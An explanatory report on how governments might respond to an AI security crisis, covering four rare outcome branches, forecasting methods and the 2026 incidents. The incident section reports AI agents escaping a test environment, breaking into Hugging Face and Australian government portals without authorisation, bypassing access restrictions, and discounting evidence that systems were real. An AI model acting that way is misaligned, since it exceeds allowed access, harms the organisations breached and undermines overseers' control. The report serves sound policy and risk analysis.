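# What might follow an AI security crisis: rare outcomes and how they depend on one another

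## What is an AI security crisis, and which rare outcomes could follow one?

An AI security crisis is an incident in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or enables a breach or attack so serious that heads of government must respond. Usually, ministers would probably order an inquiry, engineers would close the hole, and a parliament might pass a new rule. Four other courses seem less likely but would matter much more: two states go to war, the United States and China bind themselves to limits on AI, AI or military AI programmes speed up, or an alliance breaks. Each possible course is a *branch*. A *rare outcome* is a branch that looks unlikely within two years of the crisis but would have large effects.

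Shocks sometimes redirect governments. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, give three American examples. The attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow. Chorev and Predd think AI could bring even greater disruption. Because policy changed in all three examples, we can't use them to estimate how often a shock leaves policy unchanged.

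### Kinds of incident

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by acting on computers (running code, opening accounts, searching databases) with little supervision. One kind of crisis would begin with an agent breaking into outside systems without being told to. Such a break-in has already happened on a small scale. In mid-2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health-statistics portal, the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

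People can also use AI to attack. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced this kind of crisis. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a rival "open-weight" model, which anyone can download, appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. Putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer, the government's main tool until then, no longer helps much.

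Theft of a model is a stranger case because nothing stops working and nobody is hurt on the day it happens. The thief copies the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that hold the model's abilities. The danger lies in what the new owner can do with the copy, and in what the government that lost it fears they will do.

Finally, a military AI system can fail. In *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen imagines a Russian anti-aircraft system near the Syrian-Turkish border shooting down a Turkish plane. Moscow blames a malfunction in its autonomous monitoring, Turkey demands American military action under the North Atlantic Treaty, and nobody can find out whether the Russian account is true. A government could use the same excuse to cover a deliberate attack, and a real malfunction might kill enough people to create pressure for revenge anyway. Cohen also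 worries about speed, and compares autonomous weapons with the trading algorithms behind the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which erased about a trillion dollars in minutes. There is no authority above states that could step in when such systems fail. These thought experiments can show only that a crisis could start this way.

The kinds of crisis overlap. A thief can use a stolen model for an attack, and the victims may not know for days whether a person or a runaway agent is behind it.

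### What turns an incident into a crisis

Harm is the obvious test of a crisis, but official definitions set the threshold at different levels. *Name it to tame it*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets it low. Its definition of an "AI incident" includes injury to a single person, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Most such incidents don't need a response from a head of government. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre sets a much higher threshold for its top category, the "national cyber emergency". The attack must cause sustained disruption of essential services or affect national security, and lead to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. Ministers then take charge through the government's crisis committee.

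Very few incidents become national emergencies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), the agency counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents, those in its top three categories, in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, but none was a national emergency. This record may be a poor guide to the next few years. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale, although experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

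Publicity can draw a head of government into an incident that did little harm. The Australian portal held aggregate data on health spending, and the government said that the agent had reached no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still raised the breach with OpenAI's chief executive and then told reporters about it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The breach was probably not an AI security crisis, because its effects were minor, but someone who gave more weight to the prime minister's involvement could reasonably disagree.

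Officials have the same difficulty as events unfold. Players in the European exercises debated whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it, and Shamir and colleagues list thresholds agreed in advance among the priorities that came out of the discussions. Anyone estimating probabilities also needs such thresholds, because if an incident counted as a crisis only after governments had reacted strongly, strong reactions would follow crises by definition. Forecasters must therefore judge an incident's gravity by what leaders know in its first days.

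The standard definition of a foreign policy crisis has a similar problem. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, require that a state's highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. An AI security crisis normally involves the first two, but its definition must leave out the third, because including it would partly assume war before anyone had estimated its probability.

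Who is blamed for a crisis may matter more than the damage it does. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises that the research organisation RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. The players took the parts of senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players wanted different responses depending on who had done it, even though the deaths and damage were the same. If it was China, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI agent that had gone rogue, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to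 lock down networks. In the second half of the game, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

This is the best available evidence that attribution influences the response, but it is still weak. Each game lasted two hours. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and the rest were current or former US officials, and they had less at stake than a real president would.

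### Four branches that someone could check

A forecast is of little use if people can argue afterwards about whether it came true. Each branch therefore needs a test that an outsider could apply two years after the crisis. The two years start on the day a head of government first responds in public.

| Branch | What counts within two years | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| War between states | The armed forces of two or more states fight, with at least 1,000 battle deaths | A cyberattack alone; an armed attack with fewer deaths (a separate tally) |
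| Binding treaty | The United States and China both become parties to a legally binding agreement that limits AI | A joint statement, a voluntary pledge, a signature without ratification |
| Faster arms race | Spending, computing power or another measure of AI or military AI programmes grows faster than in the two years before, by a margin set in advance | Speeches, new strategies, growth at the old rate |
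| Alliance breakdown | A member formally suspends its obligations under a defence treaty, or withdraws from it | Quarrels, troop reductions, intelligence that one ally holds back |

Research on war usually sets the threshold at 1,000 battle deaths. By that standard, a missile strike on a data centre that killed forty people would not be a war, although it might be a more likely response than a war, so smaller armed attacks are counted separately. Each side in the fighting must also include a state involved in the crisis, so that unrelated wars don't count.

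The treaty test names two countries because they lead in AI. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a Canadian workshop of about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend arms-control agreements among the leading AI powers. They also suggest that other governments lay the foundations if those powers won't cooperate yet. A preparatory agreement of that kind might prove important, but it would not meet the test.

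A faster arms race is the hardest outcome to identify, because AI programmes are growing anyway. If a military AI budget grew by 20 per cent a year both before and after the crisis, it would be larger, but its growth would not have sped up. A crisis could even slow AI development. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a "stall", which they consider unlikely, in which AI in 2030 is barely more advanced than today. They name a significant global cyber event as a possible cause.

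The alliance test is strict and will miss some real damage. Cohen suggests that allies might doubt a country's commitment if it replaced its troops abroad with autonomous weapons. Such doubt could weaken an alliance for years without any member leaving. A low probability for this branch is therefore partly due to the strictness of the test.

None of the tests requires proof that the crisis caused the outcome, since historians could dispute that for decades. One can instead compare the chance of a war, for example, in the two years after a crisis with the chance in a two-year period without a crisis. But that difference overstates the effect of the crisis if hostility between two states had made both the crisis and the war more likely.

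"Catastrophic" would be the wrong label for the four branches as a group. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses "catastrophic risk" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A war could reach that scale, but one with 1,000 deaths might not, and a treaty might do no harm.

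If events meet none of the four tests, the result is the *ordinary outcome*, in which little changes, though there may still be an inquiry, some sanctions or a domestic law. Past experience suggests this outcome is more likely, at least for cyberattacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, but expects AI to change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts that has limited such operations.

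### Probabilities on a snowy morning

Explaining the rest of the subject requires a few terms from probability, which a simple example can introduce. Suppose a town has had 100 mornings of heavy snow. The school closed on 30 of them, and the buses did not run on 24 of those 30. The buses also did not run on 7 of the 70 mornings when the school opened.

An *event tree* is a diagram that starts from one event and splits at each later step, with a probability on every split:

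```
Heavy snow
├── school closes (0.30)
│   ├── buses fail (0.80) ....... 0.24
│   └── buses run  (0.20) ....... 0.06
└── school opens (0.70)
    ├── buses fail (0.10) ....... 0.07
    └── buses run  (0.90) ....... 0.63
```

The *marginal probability* of an outcome is its chance regardless of what happens to the others. The buses failed on 24 + 7 = 31 mornings, so their marginal probability of failing is 31 per cent. The *conditional probability* of an outcome is its chance given that another event has happened. When the school is closed, the buses fail 80 per cent of the time. The *joint probability* of two outcomes is the chance that both happen. For a closed school and failed buses, it is 24 per cent, shown at the end of the top path.

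*Dependence* means that learning about one outcome changes the probability of another. For example, a parent who hears that the school has closed should raise their estimated chance of a bus failure from 31 to 80 per cent. Deep snow and ice on the roads cause both, so the closure is evidence of a bus failure even though it doesn't cause one.

Here the crisis takes the place of the snow, so every branch's probability is already conditional on a crisis having happened. Calling such a probability "marginal" means only that it assumes nothing about whether the other branches happen.

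The probabilities of the four branches need to add up to 100 per cent only if exactly one branch must happen. In the town, the marginal probabilities of a closed school and of a bus failure on a snowy morning are 30 and 31 per cent, and the probability of neither is 63 per cent. These add up to 124 per cent because the 24 mornings in every 100 with both troubles count twice. The four numbers at the ends of the paths do add up to 100, because each morning follows exactly one path.

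The branches can likewise overlap, and they don't cover every outcome. A war could speed up military AI programmes and split an alliance, and two frightened governments could sign a treaty after the fighting stopped. The ordinary outcome meets none of the tests, and a stall in AI development might not either. Each of the four branches can happen or not, which makes sixteen combinations, and the probabilities that must sum to one are those of the combinations, not those of the four branches.

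The players in Smith and colleagues' RAND exercises saw a mobilisation against China and deep cooperation with China as mutually exclusive. They probably are in any single week, but two years is long enough for a government to try one, learn that it blamed the wrong culprit, and turn to the other.

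## What followed the AI security incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, it emerged that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. Governments had to respond to real events rather than scripted ones like those in the RAND and European exercises. None of the incidents was clearly an AI security crisis, because none did grave harm, but they are the closest thing so far to a test of how governments respond when AI agents attack without orders.

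### The break-ins

The biggest break-in happened in July. Two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). About 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Hugging Face announced the hack, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

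In the same month, Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised three unnamed organisations. By September the count had risen to four. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing login credentials. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

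After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its training and evaluation records to see what else its agents had done, and found the Australian case.

### An email to a public inbox

During an internal evaluation on 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model was searching for answers to questions about Australia. It reached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, bypassed its restrictions and opened a section of private files. OpenAI says the model obtained aggregate health data and internal file names.

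OpenAI told the government about the breach on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened and roughly four weeks after the company learned of it in August, as Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. It wrote to a generic email address that staff check once a day. The company said it had wanted to investigate first and give a full account.

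Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and said it had not led to any broader compromise of the country's network. He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about both the intrusion and how late and casually the company had reported it. Much of Australia's later response concerned the reporting.

OpenAI apologised within a week, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It promised money for cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times. It also named three more bodies whose sites its models had accessed: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI thought the access to the institute's site was too minor to disclose, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access".

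On 2 October OpenAI disclosed another case. A model had queried the fire-history service of the New South Wales parks agency in a way that went beyond its intended use, and had gathered unpublished summary statistics. State officials believe this also happened in June, but OpenAI told them only on 1 October. ABC News called the parks agency the second Australian agency that OpenAI had hacked. It was the fifth site that OpenAI had named, and a notice about a sixth followed, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

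Altman declined to appear at the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and sent OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon apologised and called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, would support a legal duty to report breaches, and had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the hearing that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

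### What Australia decided

The government had commissioned a rapid review in September. On 10 November Albanese published its 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI breaches with time limits. There is no new duty yet and no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Some headlines, such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), make the rule sound settled.

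Australia may adopt tougher measures. The government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is also weighing a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This would presumably make a company criminally liable for not stopping its own agents.

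Albanese's own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), led the review. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judges that the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. The government had well-tested procedures for malicious hacking, but they did not suit an unintended incident. Officials weren't sure whether the breach was something new, so the government as a whole did not consider its wider implications early on. The reviewers expect more incidents.

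They proposed staff exchanges with the leading AI developers. They also advised the government to keep encouraging those companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, because that would give the government more leverage over them.

### The June directive

The US government restricted two AI models before the public knew about any of these break-ins. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. As written, the order applied to citizens of allied countries such as Australia as well as to Chinese citizens.

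Two days earlier, Forecasting Research had finished asking AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and 50 per cent by 2030. The June directive was a similar step, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

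### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The main international step came in late September, when the United States and China agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House, which now calls AI "super intelligence", announced on 25 September that the two countries had "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel. It expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text has "in November".

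China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The channel probably does not exist yet. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described it as something the two sides had agreed to create. A week later there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

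Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, which may or may not count as the promised November exchange. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But in that report he mentions neither the alert channel nor a formal session of the dialogue, and nothing public appears to confirm that either was under way by early December.

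Even the new understanding is imprecise about which decisions it covers. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" military operations, and the second wording would leave out many decisions.

The Australian case also shows a weakness that even a working channel would have, which is that a government can pass on only what it knows, and it often depends on a company to tell it. If OpenAI's breach had hit a Chinese ministry and the company had taken twelve weeks to report it, a hotline would not have helped much in the meantime, and Beijing might have found the intruder first and drawn its own conclusions.

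### Scoring the record

If we treat the Australian breach as a crisis, the two-year period for the four branches began with Albanese's disclosure on 23 September 2026. Little more than ten weeks have passed, so any score is provisional.

The states involved in the incidents have not gone to war with one another. The United States was at war with Iran in 2026, but Iran had no part in the break-ins.

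There is also no binding treaty. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. The channel, the dialogue and the Shenzhen understanding may prove useful, but none is a ratified agreement that limits AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

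No alliance has ended either. The breach put some strain on technology relations between Australia and the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But Albanese directed his anger at a company, and his government kept courting American AI firms.

The fourth branch, a faster arms race, can't be scored yet, because ten weeks of spending figures would mostly be noise.

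So far the outcome has been ordinary: an inquiry, an apology and some plans for domestic law. The period included both rivalry and cooperation. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and three days later Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI. The RAND players had seen mobilisation and cooperation as alternatives, but much milder versions of both happened within a single week.

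### Which steps were responses?

The table separates the steps that officials themselves linked to the break-ins from those that happened in the same months but may not have been reactions to them.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Link to the break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US directive on two Anthropic models | Came six days before the Medicare breach |
| September | Australia's rapid review | The reviewers name the breach as the trigger |
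| 25 September | US–China agreement on a channel and a dialogue | The quoted announcements do not mention the break-ins |
| 10 November | Australia accepts the 18 recommendations | Direct: they come from the review |
| 16 November | Tighter US chip controls | Bessent gave no such link |
| 19 November | US–China understanding on military AI | Bessent gave no such link |

Only the Australian steps are clearly connected to an incident, and even there the breach was probably not the only cause. Earlier in the year, Albanese had already announced an office to coordinate AI oversight. The breach seems to have strengthened existing plans for regulation and made incident reporting a higher priority.

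It is harder to tell whether the incidents led to the US–China channel. American officials announced plans for it before Trump and Xi met, as Kelly and colleagues point out, and economic officials from both countries had discussed early warnings at meetings in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Australian breach became public only on the first day of Xi's visit, so it can hardly have started those talks, but the July break-ins could have. It would be natural to want a channel for reporting incidents after a summer full of them, but the public record doesn't show whether the two governments would have agreed to one anyway.

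Officials' accounts of their motives deserve some suspicion, because they may overstate or understate an incident's influence. A government that already wants a law has good reason to say a scandal made it necessary. An American administration that wants to protect its AI companies has little reason to say publicly that their mistakes led it to negotiate with China.

### How far the record reaches

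None of the more than a dozen break-ins led to a war, but that is weak evidence that war is very unlikely after the next one, because the break-ins were not independent. They came to light in one wave, from four American companies that tested models in similar ways, and all the Australian cases surfaced through one company's search of its own records. Together they are closer to one case than to twelve, and the next section explains how little anyone can infer from a single case.

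The harm in the Australian case was also very small, whereas the imagined attack in the RAND exercises had already killed people. The case came nowhere near the scale of the AI-driven events that Forecasting Research asked its panel about, which kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62 per cent.

The question of blame, which sharply divided the RAND players, hardly arose in 2026. The Australian government did not have to work out which foreign power was inside the Medicare portal, because the company responsible wrote to admit it. The company came from an allied country and wanted to build data centres in Australia. A hostile state would deny responsibility, and if a model were stolen, there might be no one to admit it. The calm of 2026 therefore does not contradict the exercises, because their players would also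 have been least likely to use force under the conditions of that year.

The known incidents may be a biased sample. Most of them came to light because a company investigated and reported what it found. The record would not include an intrusion that a company missed or a government kept secret, nor that government's response. Secret responses could be milder than the public ones or much harsher.

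The finding most likely to carry over to a worse crisis is that Australian officials were slow to see the wider significance of an intruder that meant no harm, because their procedures were suited to malicious attackers. This problem came from how the government had organised itself, not from how little damage the breach did, so it could easily recur when people are dying. A government might then spend the first days of the crisis responding to a hostile attacker that does not exist.

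## How can a probability be put on something that has never happened?

No clear AI security crisis has happened yet, so nobody can count how often one leads to a war or a treaty. Forecasters can still estimate the probability by counting similar cases, splitting the path to the outcome into steps, asking people, or asking AI models. The estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more, so anyone who uses one needs to know which method produced it and how that method tends to go wrong.

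### Counting similar cases

A *base rate* is the share of past cases in which something happened. The forecaster has to choose which set of cases to use, called the *reference class*. To estimate the chance of war after an AI crisis, one could use the share of foreign policy crises, as Brecher and Wilkenfeld define them, that led to war. But their definition already requires a high probability of military hostilities, so the rate would probably be too high. Cyberattacks between states would probably give too low a rate, because hardly any of them have killed people.

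The choice of which cases to count can change a base rate tenfold. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports on forecasters who judged in 1988 and 1997 which states would openly become nuclear powers. The researchers asked only about plausible candidates, and over 25 years the answer to 5 of their 42 questions turned out to be yes, a base rate of 12 per cent. If they had asked about all of the world's roughly 200 states both times, the same five would have made a base rate of about 1 per cent. Both rates are correct, but 1 per cent would be misleading as an estimate for Iran, as would 12 per cent for Iceland.

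Suppose none of the ten cases in our reference class led to war. Ten cases can't show that war is impossible, so the estimate should be above zero. The usual correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds two imaginary cases, one with the event and one without. If the event happened *s* times in *n* cases, the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). For zero wars in ten cases, that is 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

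The record of ten peaceful cases also limits how high the probability of war could plausibly be. If each case has a probability *p* of leading to war, the chance that all ten stay peaceful is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 26 per cent, a value statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. Any lower probability fits the record reasonably well.

| Cases, none with the event | Laplace's rule | 95 per cent upper bound |
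|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 63% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
| 30 | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1% |

A single peaceful case therefore rules out almost nothing, and it takes about 300 to push the upper bound down to 1 per cent.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, and related cases provide less evidence. If our ten incidents came in three waves, and the incidents within each wave had the same causes and faced the same governments with the same attitudes, we may have closer to three cases. The estimate then rises from 8 to 20 per cent, and the upper bound from 26 to 63 per cent. The break-ins of 2026 were numerous but came to light in one wave, so they belong near the top of the table.

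Laplace's rule also takes no account of what the event is. If neither a war, nor a treaty, nor the resignation of the Pope followed any of the ten incidents, the rule gives each a probability of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, after the next one. With so few cases, the result also depends heavily on a conventional starting assumption. Laplace assumed that before we look at any cases, every probability from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 100 per cent, and gives 4.5 per cent for the same ten cases.

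### Splitting the path into steps

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have few disasters to count, so they draw event trees and estimate the probability of each branch separately. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, want to apply such methods to AI because they think current assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, which an event tree would at least put in writing.

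A simple path from an AI crisis to war might have four steps. A government blames a foreign state, it orders a military strike, the other state strikes back, and the fighting kills at least 1,000 people. Different evidence bears on each step. The RAND exercises, for example, provide some evidence about blame but little about how many people would die. Two analysts who disagree about the overall probability can also find the step on which they disagree.

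The most common error is to multiply the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four steps a probability of 20 per cent, judging each as things look today. Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. But by the time the third step arises, the first two have happened, and a country just hit by foreign missiles is much more likely to attack than it was the week before. If the first step stays at 20 per cent and each later step has a 50 per cent chance given those before it, the answer is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 1 in 40, which is about sixteen times as high. The correct tree needs these conditional probabilities, which are hard to judge because the forecaster has to imagine how ministers would think in a situation that now looks far-fetched.

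A tree can also leave out a path that nobody thought of. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the role of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman and caused an international incident. The four-step path to war also leaves out possibilities, such as a war that begins when a military AI system mistakes an exercise for an attack. An analyst can add a branch for "some other way", but must then guess its probability.

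Omissions can also make the total too high. A tree that goes straight from the first strike to a war overstates the risk because it leaves out the chance that the other side doesn't retaliate. Someone who wants an outcome to look unlikely can add steps. If ten steps each seem 80 per cent likely, multiplying their probabilities gives only 11 per cent, even if several are the same step under different names.

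### Asking experts and superforecasters

*Elicitation* means obtaining probabilities from people in a structured way. The most relevant recent example is the Forecasting Research survey of May and June 2026. It was the ninth wave of a panel that answers questions about AI repeatedly, to track changes of opinion. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public took part. For many questions, they had to assume a particular speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

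The median expert put the probability of a major AI-driven event by 2050 at 62 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the median superforecaster and 35 per cent for the public. The experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035. For the experts, that implies a probability of about 31 per cent by 2035.

Tetlock and colleagues use a formula that can also convert these numbers into the risk for a shorter period. If the risk in each year is *f*, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. A yearly risk of 1 per cent therefore becomes 63 per cent over a century. The experts' forecasts for 2035 and 2050 both fit a steady risk of about 4 per cent a year, or 8 per cent over two years. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from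 cyberattacks. Many events of that kind would be AI security crises, so the forecasts help estimate how likely such a crisis is, but not what would follow it.

The survey also asked about a much larger disaster, in which AI directly causes more than 10 per cent of the people alive to die within five years. For 2030, the median expert put the probability at 0.08 per cent under slow progress and 1 per cent under rapid progress. Forecasting Research says rapid progress raises the risk roughly five-fold. That fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rise is about twelve-fold.

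The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of such a disaster this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30 per cent if it is slow. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. On that view, AI's share would include a war that could have happened without AI but that AI made more likely.

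Some forecasters wrote that a catastrophe on this scale was less likely because smaller disasters would come first and push governments into protective measures. In giving low probabilities, they therefore already assumed a strong political response to an AI crisis. This matters for the four branches because someone who expected the ordinary outcome after a crisis would have to raise those probabilities.

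These are forecasts of catastrophe, not of the four branches. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, some 800,000 times the deaths that the test for war requires. The probability of a treaty has no simple relation to the probability of such a disaster.

Small differences in the question can greatly change the estimate. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Another panel gave only 1 per cent by 2030, even if progress is rapid. In the MIT study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap, though the two groups may also have held different views.

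A question about an outcome of a crisis would have to take the form "if there is a crisis, how likely is this outcome within two years?" Researchers have asked questions of this form about other rare events. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI models reached certain abilities in biology. How well people answer such "if" questions is a separate matter that belongs with the discussion of models of dependence.

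The main weakness of elicitation is that informed people disagree widely, and discussion doesn't bring their estimates much closer. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, divided into a group concerned about AI and a group of sceptics. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. After long discussion, neither group had moved much. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who runs such studies, admits that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities.

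Forecasters also disagree about near-term events that have nothing to do with AI. In June 2026, Sentinel's *Global Risks Weekly Roundup #26/2026* (2026), the bulletin of a team that forecasts global risks, reported a median probability of 14 per cent that Ukraine would control all of Crimea by the end of the year. Individual forecasts ranged from 3 to 75 per cent. A reader who saw only the median would think the team knew much more than it did.

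### Asking AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each week, every model does its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits a probability with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline number is the median of the four forecasts.

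The table compares the models' median with the experts' forecasts from the ninth survey. All the numbers are for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, median | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

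The models' estimates also differ from one another. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5 per cent, five times as much.

The dashboard also tests how the forecasts depend on progress in AI. Each model first predicted the highest score that any AI system would have six months later on an index of general capability. It then assumed faster progress, with the top score reaching a level that it had given only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. This raised the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47 per cent to about 0.67 per cent. The factor is much smaller than the twelve-fold difference in the experts' answers, but the assumption is also much milder, since a somewhat better model in six months would still be far from matching the best humans at everything.

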